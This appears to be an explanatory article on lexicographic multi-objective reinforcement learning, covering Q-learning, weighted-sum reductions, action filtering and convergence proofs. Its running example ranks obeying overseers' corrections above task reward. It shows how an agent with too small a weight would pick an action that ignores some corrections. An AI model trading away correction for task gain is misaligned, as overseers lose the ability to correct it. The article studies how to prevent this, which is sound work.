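# Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Algorithms and Guarantees

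## Reinforcement learning with objectives in strict order

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of some numerical signal, the reward. There is ordinarily one reward, but lexicographic multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several, in strict order of priority. The agent should do as well as possible on the first, then as well as possible on the second without doing worse on the first, and so on down the list. The name comes from the dictionary, where the first letter in which two words differ decides their order. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published one of the first algorithms for such problems in 1998. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) generalised it and proved that, under some important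 conditions, their versions converge to the right behaviour.

### Markov decision processes and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a driving task, the state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions might be amounts of steering and braking.

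A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one may choose randomly among several. Learning is a search for a good policy.

The smallest MDP that is still of some use has a single state. The agent picks one of three actions, A, B or C, collects a reward, finds itself in the same state again, and picks again, forever. Suppose that the reward measures how well the agent obeys corrections from the people in charge of it, and that A pays 1, B pays 1 and C pays 0.95. (C might stand for a way of working that ignores one correction in twenty.)

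Since the process never ends, a plain sum of rewards would be infinite for all three actions. The discount factor γ keeps the sum finite by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one received now. A policy's return, J, is its expected discounted sum of rewards. For a constant reward r, the return is r × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r. Always taking A or always taking B therefore gives a return of 100, and always taking C gives 95.

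### Q-values and how an agent learns them

A return describes a whole policy. To choose between actions, the agent needs the Q-value, which is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Under the policy "always B", taking C now has a Q-value of 0.95 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.95, compared with 100 for A or B. Taking C once therefore lowers the return by 0.05, while always taking C lowers it by 5. Both figures are gaps, where a gap is the smallest non-zero difference between two actions' Q-values or between two policies' returns. The figure of 5 is the gap in returns only among policies that always take the same action, because a policy that takes C very rarely can have a return as close to 100 as one likes. The distinction between the two gaps matters because some guarantees for lexicographic methods depend on them.

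If the agent knew the transition probabilities and the rewards, it could compute Q-values directly. Usually it does not, and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the best-known method for this, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent revises one entry:

```
Q(s, a)  ←  (1 − α) · Q(s, a)  +  α · ( r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )
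```

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The term in the last bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action in the current table. If all three entries start at 0, α is 0.1, and the agent first tries C, the entry for C becomes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If it then tries A, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 0.095, about 1.094, and the entry for A becomes 0.109. With further updates, the entries rise towards 100, 100 and 99.95.

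The table entries converge to the correct values with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate α shrinks slowly enough that its values sum to infinity but quickly enough that their squares have a finite sum. Once the entries are correct, the agent acts optimally by taking the action with the highest entry in its current state.

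Policy gradient methods represent the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, instead of using the table. The algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to those parameters in the direction that raises J. These methods suit problems with too many states or actions to list. Many of them also train a critic, a learned estimate of value that guides the updates.

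### Several rewards, and an order on them

The one-state agent now gets two rewards, one for obeying corrections (objective 1) and one for its task (objective 2). The task reward is 2 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. A multi-objective MDP is an MDP whose reward is a vector with one number per objective. Every policy in it has a vector of returns, here (J1, J2).

| Always take | Obeying, per step | Task, per step | Returns (J1, J2) |
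|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (100, 200) |
| B | 1 | 5 | (100, 500) |
| C | 0.95 | 9 | (95, 900) |

B is better than A because it does as well on obeying and better on the task. C's vector is worse than B's on one entry and better on the other, so choosing between them requires a preference. According to Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the most common way to supply one is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. A strict priority order is another way to express a preference, and it requires no weights.

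*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a vector u as lexicographically greater than a vector v if u has the larger entry at the first position where they differ. For example, (100, 500) is greater than (100, 200) because the first entries tie and 500 is larger than 200. It is also greater than (95, 900) because 100 is larger than 95, so the second entries don't matter.

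Applied to policies, the order leads to a recursive definition. Skalse and colleagues build a nested sequence of policy sets, each of which keeps only the best of the one before:

```
Π0  =  all policies
Πi  =  the policies in Πi−1 with the highest Ji of any policy in Πi−1,   for i = 1, …, m
```

With m objectives, a policy is lexicographically optimal if it belongs to the last set, Πm. The paper's general version also keeps policies that fall short of the best by no more than a chosen amount, and setting all those amounts to zero gives the strict definition above. The maximum at stage 2 is taken only over Π1, so the best task return that any policy could reach, 900, does not affect it.

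In the example, Π0 contains every policy for choosing among A, B and C, including random mixtures. Any policy that ever takes C has a J1 below 100, so Π1 contains the policies that choose only A or B, in any proportion. Among those, J2 ranges from 200 for always choosing A to 500 for always choosing B, so Π2 contains only the policy that always chooses B, which is lexicographically optimal.

The strict order rules out C entirely. A policy that takes C with probability p at each step, and B otherwise, has a return of 100 − 5p on objective 1 and 500 + 400p on objective 2. Compared with always taking B, this policy at p = 0.001 loses 0.005 on objective 1 and gains 0.4 on objective 2, but it still ranks lower. The same is true for every p above zero, however large the task reward.

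The units of the task reward therefore do not matter. Multiplying every task reward by 1,000 changes the returns to (100, 200,000) for A, (100, 500,000) for B and (95, 900,000) for C. C is still eliminated on the first entry and B still beats A on the second, so B remains optimal. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, which covers a wider set of harmless changes. A designer may multiply any objective by a positive constant, add a constant to it, or add to it any multiple of a higher-ranked objective. These changes do not include adding a lower-ranked objective to a higher-ranked one.

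### What kind of policy is optimal

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions, ranked rewards and discounting has a deterministic policy that is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. A policy is optimal in this sense exactly when, in each state, it takes an action whose vector of optimal Q-values is lexicographically greatest. For actions A, B and C, these vectors are (100, 497), (100, 500) and (99.95, 504). C has the highest second entry, because one step of C followed by B would add 4 to the task return, but C is not optimal because its first entry is lower.

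Constrained MDPs, the most familiar alternative, lack these properties. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the return on one reward while keeping other returns above or below fixed limits. Suppose the designer requires J1 to be at least 98 and wants J2 to be as high as possible. The best stationary policy then takes C 40% of the time and B the rest, for returns of (98, 660). This policy has to randomise, and Shakerinava and colleagues point out that in larger problems the best stationary policy can also depend on where the agent starts.

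The designer also has to choose the limit. If it is set at 101, no policy qualifies. If it is set at 95, the agent chooses C and gets 5 fewer points of obedience than it could have. Skalse and colleagues' main argument for a strict order over a constraint is that the designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing in advance how safe a policy can be.

A strict order has its own weakness, because a tiny gain in a higher-priority objective outweighs any loss in a lower one. In the example, the task reward affects the choice between A and B only because they tie on objective 1. If A gave a reward of 1.0001 for obeying instead of 1, A would be the only member of Π1, and the agent would give up 300 points of task return for a hundredth of a point of J1. Exact ties are uncommon in realistic problems and rarer still among learned estimates, so most of the practical algorithms treat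 two values as equal if they are within a small tolerance τ of each other.

### Why people want a strict order

Safety is the usual reason for putting objectives in strict order. Skalse and colleagues use the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws. They argue that there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward for such a task that never encourages the agent to put a lower-priority law first. Shakerinava and colleagues also use these laws as an illustration.

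*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises driving reward functions that simply add up safety, progress, comfort and rule-following, since this gives safety the same weight as progress, and notes that designers have little guidance when they tune the weights by hand. It also describes a Q-learning system that ranks four goals instead: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. According to Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, weighted sums in driving often produce policies that violate safety constraints. In robotics-style simulations, *LexiSafe* (2026) places costs for crashing and for speeding above the task reward, and reports that the trained policy met whichever cost the designers ranked first before it improved on the rest. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also describes a system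 for rule-following agents that ranks avoiding norm violations above reward.

Not every safety problem needs a strict order of objectives. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a strict order is appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded against each other, which they think may be the less common case. They also concede that a simpler single reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment.

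Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept and not obstruct correction, modification or shutdown by its legitimate overseers. When corrigibility is the first objective, task performance matters only when choosing among policies that do as well as possible on accepting correction, as B does in the example.

Researchers have four main families of method for finding such policies:

- Single-reward reductions fold the ranked rewards into one number, typically a weighted sum with a heavy weight on the higher objective, and run an ordinary algorithm on the result.
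- Action filtering in Q-learning keeps separate Q-values for each objective and, in every state, discards the actions that fall short on objective 1 before it compares the remainder on objective 2.
- Policy gradients with Lagrange multipliers improve the lower objective while an automatically adjusted weight, the multiplier, grows whenever the higher one slips below its required level.
- Projected policy gradients, the approach of Tercan and Prabhu and of *LPPG-RL* (2025), bend each update of the policy so that a gain on a lower objective does not come at the expense of a higher one.

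## Turning a priority order into a single reward

A designer can combine the ranked rewards into a single reward and then optimize it with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, keeping that algorithm's convergence guarantees. This works only if the best policies for the combined reward are also lexicographically optimal. For a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a short calculation gives a weight on objective 1 that is large enough to ensure this, but no single weight is large enough for every environment.

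### A sufficient weight for a known environment

Suppose two objectives share a discount factor, and the combined reward is w times the first reward plus the second. Returns are sums, so a policy with returns J1 and J2 on the two objectives has a combined return of w·J1 + J2. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any single reward, so it is enough to compare the deterministic policies.

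Let g be the gap in J1 among deterministic policies. Let R be the range of J2, the highest return on objective 2 among deterministic policies minus the lowest. Now compare a lexicographically optimal policy π* with a policy π that is not:

```
If π has a lower J1:
    π* gains at least w·g from objective 1
    π* loses at most R on objective 2
    so π* has the higher combined return whenever w·g > R

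If π has the same J1 and a lower J2:
    the J1 terms cancel, and π* has the higher combined return for any w
```

Any weight above R / g is therefore large enough. In the running example, the gap g is 100 − 95 = 5 and the range R is 900 − 200 = 700, so any weight above 140 works.

The exact requirement is weaker than the general bound. Only C comes close to B, and B has the higher combined return when 100w + 500 > 95w + 900, or w > 80. At w = 79, C has a combined return of 8,405 and B has 8,400. The general bound is higher because the range R includes A's low task return, which doesn't affect the choice between B and C.

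The result also holds for policies that randomise, even though they can make the gap in J1 arbitrarily small. A policy that takes C with probability p, and B otherwise, has a combined return of 100w + 500 − p(5w − 400). If w is above 80, this is below B's combined return for every positive p. As p shrinks, the loss on objective 1 and the gain on objective 2 shrink in proportion. The same holds in any finite discounted MDP, because the returns of a randomising policy are always an average of the returns of deterministic ones.

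The calculation needs a common discount factor, since otherwise w·J1 + J2 is not the return of any single ordinary reward. The gap and the range can also vary with the starting state, so a designer who wants the right policy from all of them must use the largest bound. A bigger drawback is that finding the exact gap means comparing the returns of all deterministic policies. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 of these, and someone who knew all their returns could pick out the lexicographically optimal one directly. In practice the bound is useful when the designer can guarantee a minimum gap in some other way. Aran Nayebi's proposal for corrigible agents, which adds several utilities with widely spaced weights, depends on a bound of this kind.

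### Why no fixed weight works everywhere

Suppose that the reward for obeying corrections under C is 1 − δ instead of 0.95, with the task rewards unchanged. Always taking C now loses 100δ on objective 1 and gains 400 on objective 2, so the agent prefers B only if w exceeds 4/δ. The weight must exceed 80 if C ignores one correction in twenty, 4,000 if it ignores one in a thousand, and 4 million if it ignores one in a million. Whatever weight the designer fixes in advance, some environment has a δ small enough to make the agent choose C. Large enough task rewards have the same effect.

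With continuous actions, a fixed weight can fail even in a single known environment. Suppose the agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the reward for obeying, J1, is 1 − x², and the task reward is 5 + 4x. The lexicographically optimal choice is x = 0, but for any finite weight w ≥ 2 on J1, the combined reward is highest at x = 2/w, which is above zero. There is no gap between the best value of J1 and the next best, because actions near x = 0 give values arbitrarily close to the maximum. The loss on J1 still shrinks quickly as the weight grows. It is 4/w², or 0.000004 at a weight of 1,000.

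Choosing a very large weight to be safe makes the second objective hard to learn. At a weight of 1,000,000, the combined Q-values of B and A are 100,000,500 and 100,000,497. Neural networks commonly store numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, where neighbouring values of this size are 8 apart. Both Q-values round to 100,000,496, so the agent cannot tell which action is better for the task.

### What a single reward assumes about preferences

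The failure of fixed weights follows from a more general result in expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
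- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given one number, its utility, so that expected utility ranks all lotteries in order of preference.

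A strict priority order violates continuity. In the running example, B ranks above A, and A above C, so continuity requires some mixture of B and C to be exactly as good as A. A mixture that gives B with probability α has returns of (95 + 5α, 900 − 400α). Its first entry matches A's only when α is 1, but its second entry is then 500 instead of 200, so no mixture is exactly as good as A.

A weight above 80 is still enough to find the best policy in this environment, but the resulting reward doesn't represent the preferences themselves. At a weight of 200, the combined returns of B, A and C are 20,500, 20,200 and 19,900, which is the correct order. But tossing a fair coin once to decide between always B and always C also has an expected combined return of 20,200. The single reward therefore ranks this gamble equal to A, while the strict order ranks it below A because its expected J1 is only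 97.5. In another environment, this difference can change which policy is best.

Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem does not require continuity, the fourth axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if utility vectors of some finite length can represent them, with expected vectors compared lexicographically. Continuity holds when a single entry is enough. Anyone who accepts the first three axioms but rejects continuity must therefore have lexicographic preferences, though the theorem does not fix how many entries the vector needs.

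### From outcomes to rewards at each step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, while the theorems above assign utilities to whole outcomes. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) connected the two for single rewards by adding an axiom called memorylessness, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. They proved that the utility of a sequence is then the reward for the first transition, plus a positive multiplier for that transition times the utility of the rest.

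Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which examines Richard Sutton's claim that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express all goals and purposes. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four. Roughly, putting the same transition in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the transition. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest transition, along with a discount factor that may vary between transitions. Without the fifth axiom, a single reward still exists, but computing it may require the agent's entire history.

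Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories, without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. The weight of 80 therefore does not contradict their result. A designer who finds a weight by studying one environment has solved a task there but has not specified a goal that carries over to other environments.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend both results to preferences without continuity. Under memorylessness, each event has a vector of rewards, and a matrix takes the place of the multiplier:

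```
u(e followed by τ)  =  r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ)
```

Here e is the first event, τ is the rest of the sequence, and Γ(e) is either zero, which makes the event terminal, or a matrix with positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. Because of these zeros, future utility on a higher-priority objective can count towards a lower-priority one, but not the reverse. If temporal γ-indifference holds with a constant γ, the matrix reduces to an ordinary discount factor applied to every objective, which fits the running example.

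### An infinitely bad outcome

A two-entry vector is enough to represent a preference that often comes up in discussions of safety. Shakerinava and colleagues suppose that one outcome is so bad that no benefit can make up for any chance of it. Under their Safety First axiom, if lotteries p and q never lead to this outcome, then a lottery that gives the unsafe outcome with any probability ε > 0, and p otherwise, is worse than q, even if p is the best safe lottery and q the worst.

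The Safety First axiom violates continuity. Let p and q be safe lotteries, with p better than q and q better than an unsafe outcome. Continuity requires a probability α at which getting p with probability α, and the unsafe outcome otherwise, is exactly as good as q. Safety First makes this mixture worse than q for every α below 1. At α = 1 the mixture is p, which is better than q, so no such α exists.

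Shakerinava and colleagues then keep continuity only for comparisons among safe outcomes, and assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. The resulting utility is (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome and (0, u′) for a safe one, where u′ is an ordinary utility. The expected first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the agent minimises that probability first and uses ordinary utility only to break ties.

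For sequences of events, the second entry weights the present step's reward by the probability that the future stays safe. If an agent collects 10 points now and then faces a 10% chance of the unsafe outcome, those points should count as only 9, whereas an ordinary discounted return on the second objective would count all 10. The first entry has no discount, so a distant disaster counts as much as an immediate one. The theorem that guarantees a deterministic optimal policy assumes multipliers below 1 on every objective, so it does not directly cover this undiscounted case.

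Safety First is a demanding axiom. If death is the unsafe outcome and staying at home is safe, it forbids crossing a busy road to buy a newspaper, because that means accepting a tiny risk of death for a small benefit. In environments where every action carries some risk, the second entry matters only when two risks are exactly equal. The axiom gives a clear reason to use a strict order, but it makes the problem of exact ties unavoidable.

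### Reducing prioritised temporal-logic goals to one reward

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, worked out a single-reward reduction for goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "always avoid this area" or "keep returning to this place forever". The agent must maximise the probabilities of meeting the goals in lexicographic order. The reduction has four steps:

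1. Translate each goal into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that follows the agent's history and marks certain transitions as accepting. A history meets the goal if it contains infinitely many accepting transitions.
2. Combine the automata with the MDP, and add a one-bit record for each goal that shows whether an accepting transition has occurred since the last reset.
3. Give the agent an extra action, "cashing in", which resets the records. With a small probability 1 − ζ, this ends the run and pays a weighted sum of the goals on record. With probability ζ, the run continues without payment.
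4. Run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning on this one reward.

An agent that keeps meeting a goal will eventually receive the reward for it with probability one, so the expected reward is close to a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting the goals. Consider deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state, and let g be the smallest non-zero difference between any two of them in the probability of meeting the same goal. By the same reasoning as the bound above, the lowest goal has weight 1, and each higher goal has at least 1 + 1/g times the weight of the goal below it. With three goals and g = 0.01, the smallest allowed weights are 1, 101 and 10,201. If one of these strategies is lexicographically better than another, its weighted sum is then at least g higher.

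The reward scheme also introduces errors, because a run can end with a reward for a goal that the agent would later have stopped meeting. In a lexicographic comparison of the probabilities, a tiny error on the first goal would outweigh a real difference on the second. With the weighted sum, the errors do no harm as long as their weighted total is below g. Hahn and colleagues bound each error by 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term pattern. With two goals, g = 0.1 and five such transitions, ζ must be above about 0.998.

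The guarantee therefore needs a finite MDP, large enough weights and a ζ close enough to 1. It also needs automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that any choices they leave open can be resolved without knowing the future. Q-learning also needs a discount factor close to 1. A journal version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), cites a worst-case bound on how close. For a two-state process in which every transition probability is 0, ½ or 1, the bound is 1 − 1/131,072, although far lower values often work.

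The same article says that the reward should not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, since the agent does not know them. But g does depend on them, so computing it requires a model of the environment. Although the learning algorithm itself needs no model, the proof that its weights are large enough relies on g.

Hahn and colleagues set the weights by hand in their experiments. By default, each goal's weight was 10 times that of the goal below, which meets their condition only if g is at least 1/9. They raised the ratio to 20 for some tasks. In one task, a robot with unreliable movement had to patrol certain fields forever, avoid dangerous fields and visit a charging field. When patrolling came first, the learned strategy met the three goals with probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which matches the optimum the researchers worked out by hand. When avoiding danger came first,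 the robot always avoided it but managed the patrol only half the time. The largest model, of a drone with a human operator, had 11,448 states, and every run finished in under four minutes.

These results, like the running example, suggest that moderate weights are often enough. In each case, though, the researchers had a complete model, so they could compute exactly how well the learned strategy met each goal and see when a weight was too small. This is much harder without a model. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) removes one source of difficulty by using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. It guarantees convergence in unknown environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, for goals that no finite stretch of past behaviour can spoil.

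### A language-model reward that reverses its priorities

A reward can also be called "lexicographic" without preserving the priority order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses such a reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write research proposals. A second language model judges whether each proposal meets each of nine criteria. The five primary criteria are grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, handling of risks, and method. The four secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation, and length.

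In the published formula, if a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of primary and secondary criteria it meets. The table compares this reward with a weighted sum that counts each primary criterion five times.

| Primary met (of 5) | Secondary met (of 4) | Published formula | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
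| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward under the published formula is 7, for a proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones. A proposal that meets all nine criteria gets 5. If the first proposal also met a fourth primary criterion, its reward would drop from 7 to 4.

The paper says the formula is meant to stop secondary criteria from diluting the signal once a proposal is nearly complete on the primary ones, and to give the model more to learn from early in training. Dropping the secondary criteria from the sum removes their influence above the threshold, but it also penalises crossing it. The paper nevertheless describes the scheme as strictly prioritising scientific rigour and attributes the model's weaker scores on innovation and length to that priority.

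The trained model improved on most primary criteria, which the formula can explain without any priority order. On the test set, its first drafts met about 1.5 primary criteria on average, and its revisions about 3.2. Most of the first drafts, at least, must have fallen below the threshold of four, where the reward is a plain count with equal weights. The training figures may differ because the test used a different judge, and the training code may not match the printed formula.

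By the sufficient-weight calculation, any weight above 4 on the primary criteria corrects the order of individual proposals, because the number of secondary criteria met ranges from 0 to 4 and the smallest difference in the number of primary criteria met is 1. The weighted sum in the table uses 5. If the judge's marks are noisy, the expected number of primary criteria met can differ between two proposals by much less than 1, and the required weight rises accordingly.

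## Q-learning that filters actions one objective at a time

Action filtering needs no weights because the agent never adds the objectives together. It keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective and compares actions on a lower-priority objective only if they have passed the filter for every higher-priority one.

### Why a state-by-state filter is enough

The method relies on dynamic programming, which finds a good policy by choosing the best action in each state separately, given the values of the states that can follow. This doesn't work for every problem with several rewards. For example, if a constraint requires J1 to be at least 98, the agent may take C on some steps. Whether it can take C now without violating the constraint depends on how often it takes C at other times, so the choice can't be made from one state alone.

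A strict order over the objectives avoids the difficulty. Let V1*(s) be the highest return on objective 1 that any policy can reach from state s. An action survives in s if taking it, and then acting as well as possible on objective 1, still gives V1*(s). Any other action gives a lower return on objective 1, however well the policy acts afterwards.

A policy that takes only surviving actions is still optimal for objective 1. Suppose it runs for n steps and then switches to a policy that is optimal for objective 1. Its return on that objective is exactly V1*(s), because each surviving action preserves the best attainable value. If it never switches, only the rewards after step n change, and discounting multiplies their total by γⁿ. Since this holds for every n and γⁿ approaches zero as n grows, the return without switching is also V1*(s).

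The policies that are best on objective 1 from every state are therefore exactly the policies of a smaller MDP that keeps only the remaining actions in each state. Objective 2 is an ordinary single-reward problem in this MDP. Solving it filters the actions again, and the process repeats for each further objective. Picking any remaining action in each state then gives a lexicographically optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step.

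Shakerinava and colleagues base their proof that such a policy always exists in a finite discounted MDP on this argument. The proof also covers rewards in which future utility on objective 1 counts towards objective 2. Every policy in the smaller MDP has the same expected future utility on objective 1, so this contribution is a fixed number for each state and action and can be included in the second reward.

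### The learning algorithm

Solving the MDPs one after another requires a model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues instead learn all the tables at once from experience, and they treat values within a tolerance τ of each other as tied. In pseudocode, their algorithm is:

```
survivors(s, i):
    keep ← all actions
    for j = 1, …, i:
        best ← highest Qj(s, a) among the actions in keep
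        keep ← the actions in keep with Qj(s, a) ≥ best − τ
    return keep

repeat:
    with probability ε:   a ← any action, at random
    otherwise:            a ← a random member of survivors(s, m)
    take a, observe rewards r1, …, rm and the next state s′
    for i = 1, …, m:
        target   ←  ri + γi · max of Qi(s′, a′) over a′ in survivors(s′, i − 1)
        Qi(s, a) ←  (1 − α) · Qi(s, a) + α · target
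    s ← s′  (or a new starting state, if s′ ends the run)
```

The rule for choosing actions is lexicographic ε-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent explores by acting at random, and otherwise it takes an action that passes every filter. For objective 1, the maximum in the update ranges over all actions, so the first table learns by ordinary Q-learning and the lower objectives never enter its updates. For objective 2, the maximum ranges only over the actions that survive objective 1. (The formula in the paper's main text filters at the current state s. The supplementary proofs filter at the next state s′, as here, and the argument needs this version.)

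The restricted maximum matters as much as the filtered choice of action. Suppose the agent first chooses between two jobs, X and Y, which give no reward themselves. X leads to a choice between A and C, Y leads only to B, and then the run ends. Both jobs allow full obedience, so they tie on objective 1. On the task, A gives a reward of 2, B gives 5 and C gives 9. With an unrestricted maximum, X appears to be worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and Y 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the agent chooses X. The filter then removes C, leaving A. With the restricted maximum, X is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the agent chooses Y.

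### Four updates on the running example

In the one-state example, both Q-tables start at 0, α is 0.1 and τ is 0.01. The table shows what happens when the agent tries C, A, B and then A again. The entries are in the order A, B, C.

| Action tried | Q1 afterwards | Survive objective 1 | Q2 afterwards | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 0, 0.095 | C | 0, 0, 0.9 | C |
| A | 0.109, 0, 0.095 | A | 0.2, 0, 0.9 | A |
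| B | 0.109, 0.111, 0.095 | A, B | 0.2, 0.520, 0.9 | B |
| A | 0.209, 0.111, 0.095 | A | 0.400, 0.520, 0.9 | A |

On the third update, the target for Q2 is 5 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 5.198. The 0.2 is the larger of the Q2 entries for A and B, since the filter has excluded C, whose Q2 entry is 0.9. The agent now correctly prefers B, but only because the Q1 entries for A and B happen to be close. Another update to A raises its Q1 entry almost 0.1 above B's, so B fails the filter and the agent prefers A.

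Early preferences like this are poor predictors of the final policy. With enough updates, both tables approach the optimal Q-values, and the agent settles on B.

### Variants of the update

The algorithm also works with other estimates of the next state's value. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. Expected SARSA uses the average Q-value over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. Neither needs a filter inside the update, because the agent has already filtered the actions it chooses from. Occasional random actions affect the estimates, but their influence disappears as exploration fades.

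Double Q-learning addresses a different problem, which is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. The lexicographic version keeps two tables per objective. The agent tosses a coin to choose which table to update, uses that table to find the best surviving action at s′, and takes the action's value from the other table. In the example above, this value averages 0 if the two tables' errors are independent. To select actions, the agent averages the two tables.

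### The 1998 algorithm as the case of zero tolerance

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, considered problems with several optimal solutions, where a further criterion should decide among them. According to Skalse and colleagues, their algorithm is the one above with lexicographic ε-greedy choice and τ = 0. They gave conditions under which stationary policies are optimal and reported preliminary experiments. Skalse and colleagues point out that they did not prove that the algorithm reaches the desired policy.

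Gábor and colleagues warned that the analysis needs special care because entry-by-entry convergence differs from convergence in the lexicographic order. For example, the vector (1 − 1/n, 1,000) ranks below (1, 0) for every n, but approaches (1, 1,000), which ranks above (1, 0), as n grows. Learned estimates raise the same difficulty. At zero tolerance, the Q1 entries for A and B can both approach 100 without ever being equal, so the agent chooses whichever action has the slightly higher estimate, and the task reward never affects the choice.

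### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy with any of the updates above. There are five conditions, the last of which requires a positive tolerance smaller than the gaps between Q-values. The other four are close to those for ordinary Q-learning:

1. The MDP has finitely many states and actions. Each table then has finitely many entries, and the agent can try every one of them repeatedly.
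2. All rewards are bounded. This limits how far a single noisy observation can throw off an estimate.
3. Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy ends the run with probability one.
4. For each state and action, the learning rates shrink at the pace that ordinary Q-learning needs. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit qualifies. A constant rate of 0.1 does not, because the estimates would go on fluctuating with the latest noise.

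The fourth condition also requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. The entry for a state and action changes only when the agent takes that action in that state, and no learning rate exceeds 1, so a finite number of updates can't give the learning rates the infinite sum they need. In the example, the agent must keep trying C, the action that ignores some corrections. The exploration rate ε must fall to zero so that the final policy is optimal, but slowly enough that its values also sum to infinity.

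Exploration can still be rare. If ε is 1/t at step t, the agent makes about 14 random choices in its first million steps, and about five of those are C. This schedule would not work in practice, because if the agent happens to prefer A early on, it also gets only about five random trials of B. Ordinary Q-learning would lose nothing by staying with A, which is optimal on objective 1, but the lexicographic version has to estimate both A and B accurately before it can recognise that they tie.

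Some environments make the fourth condition impossible to meet. If an action leads to a state from which the agent can never return, and the run does not restart, the agent can take that action only once. Skalse and colleagues' algorithm returns to a starting state whenever a run ends, which helps in a simulator. Outside a simulator, repeating a harmful action without limit may be unacceptable. They state that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy in the limit but not safety during learning.

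### How the proof works

The proof shows by induction over the objectives that, for each n, the first n tables converge to the Q-values of lexicographically optimal policies. The base case, n = 0, is trivial.

If the first n tables converge, then after some finite time their entries are accurate enough that the filters keep exactly the right actions in every state. In the example, this happens once every Q1 entry is within 0.005 of its final value. The entries for A and B then differ by at most 0.01, which is the tolerance, so both survive. The entry for C is at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 below the best, so the filter removes C. A finite MDP has finitely many states, so a single finite time works for all of them.

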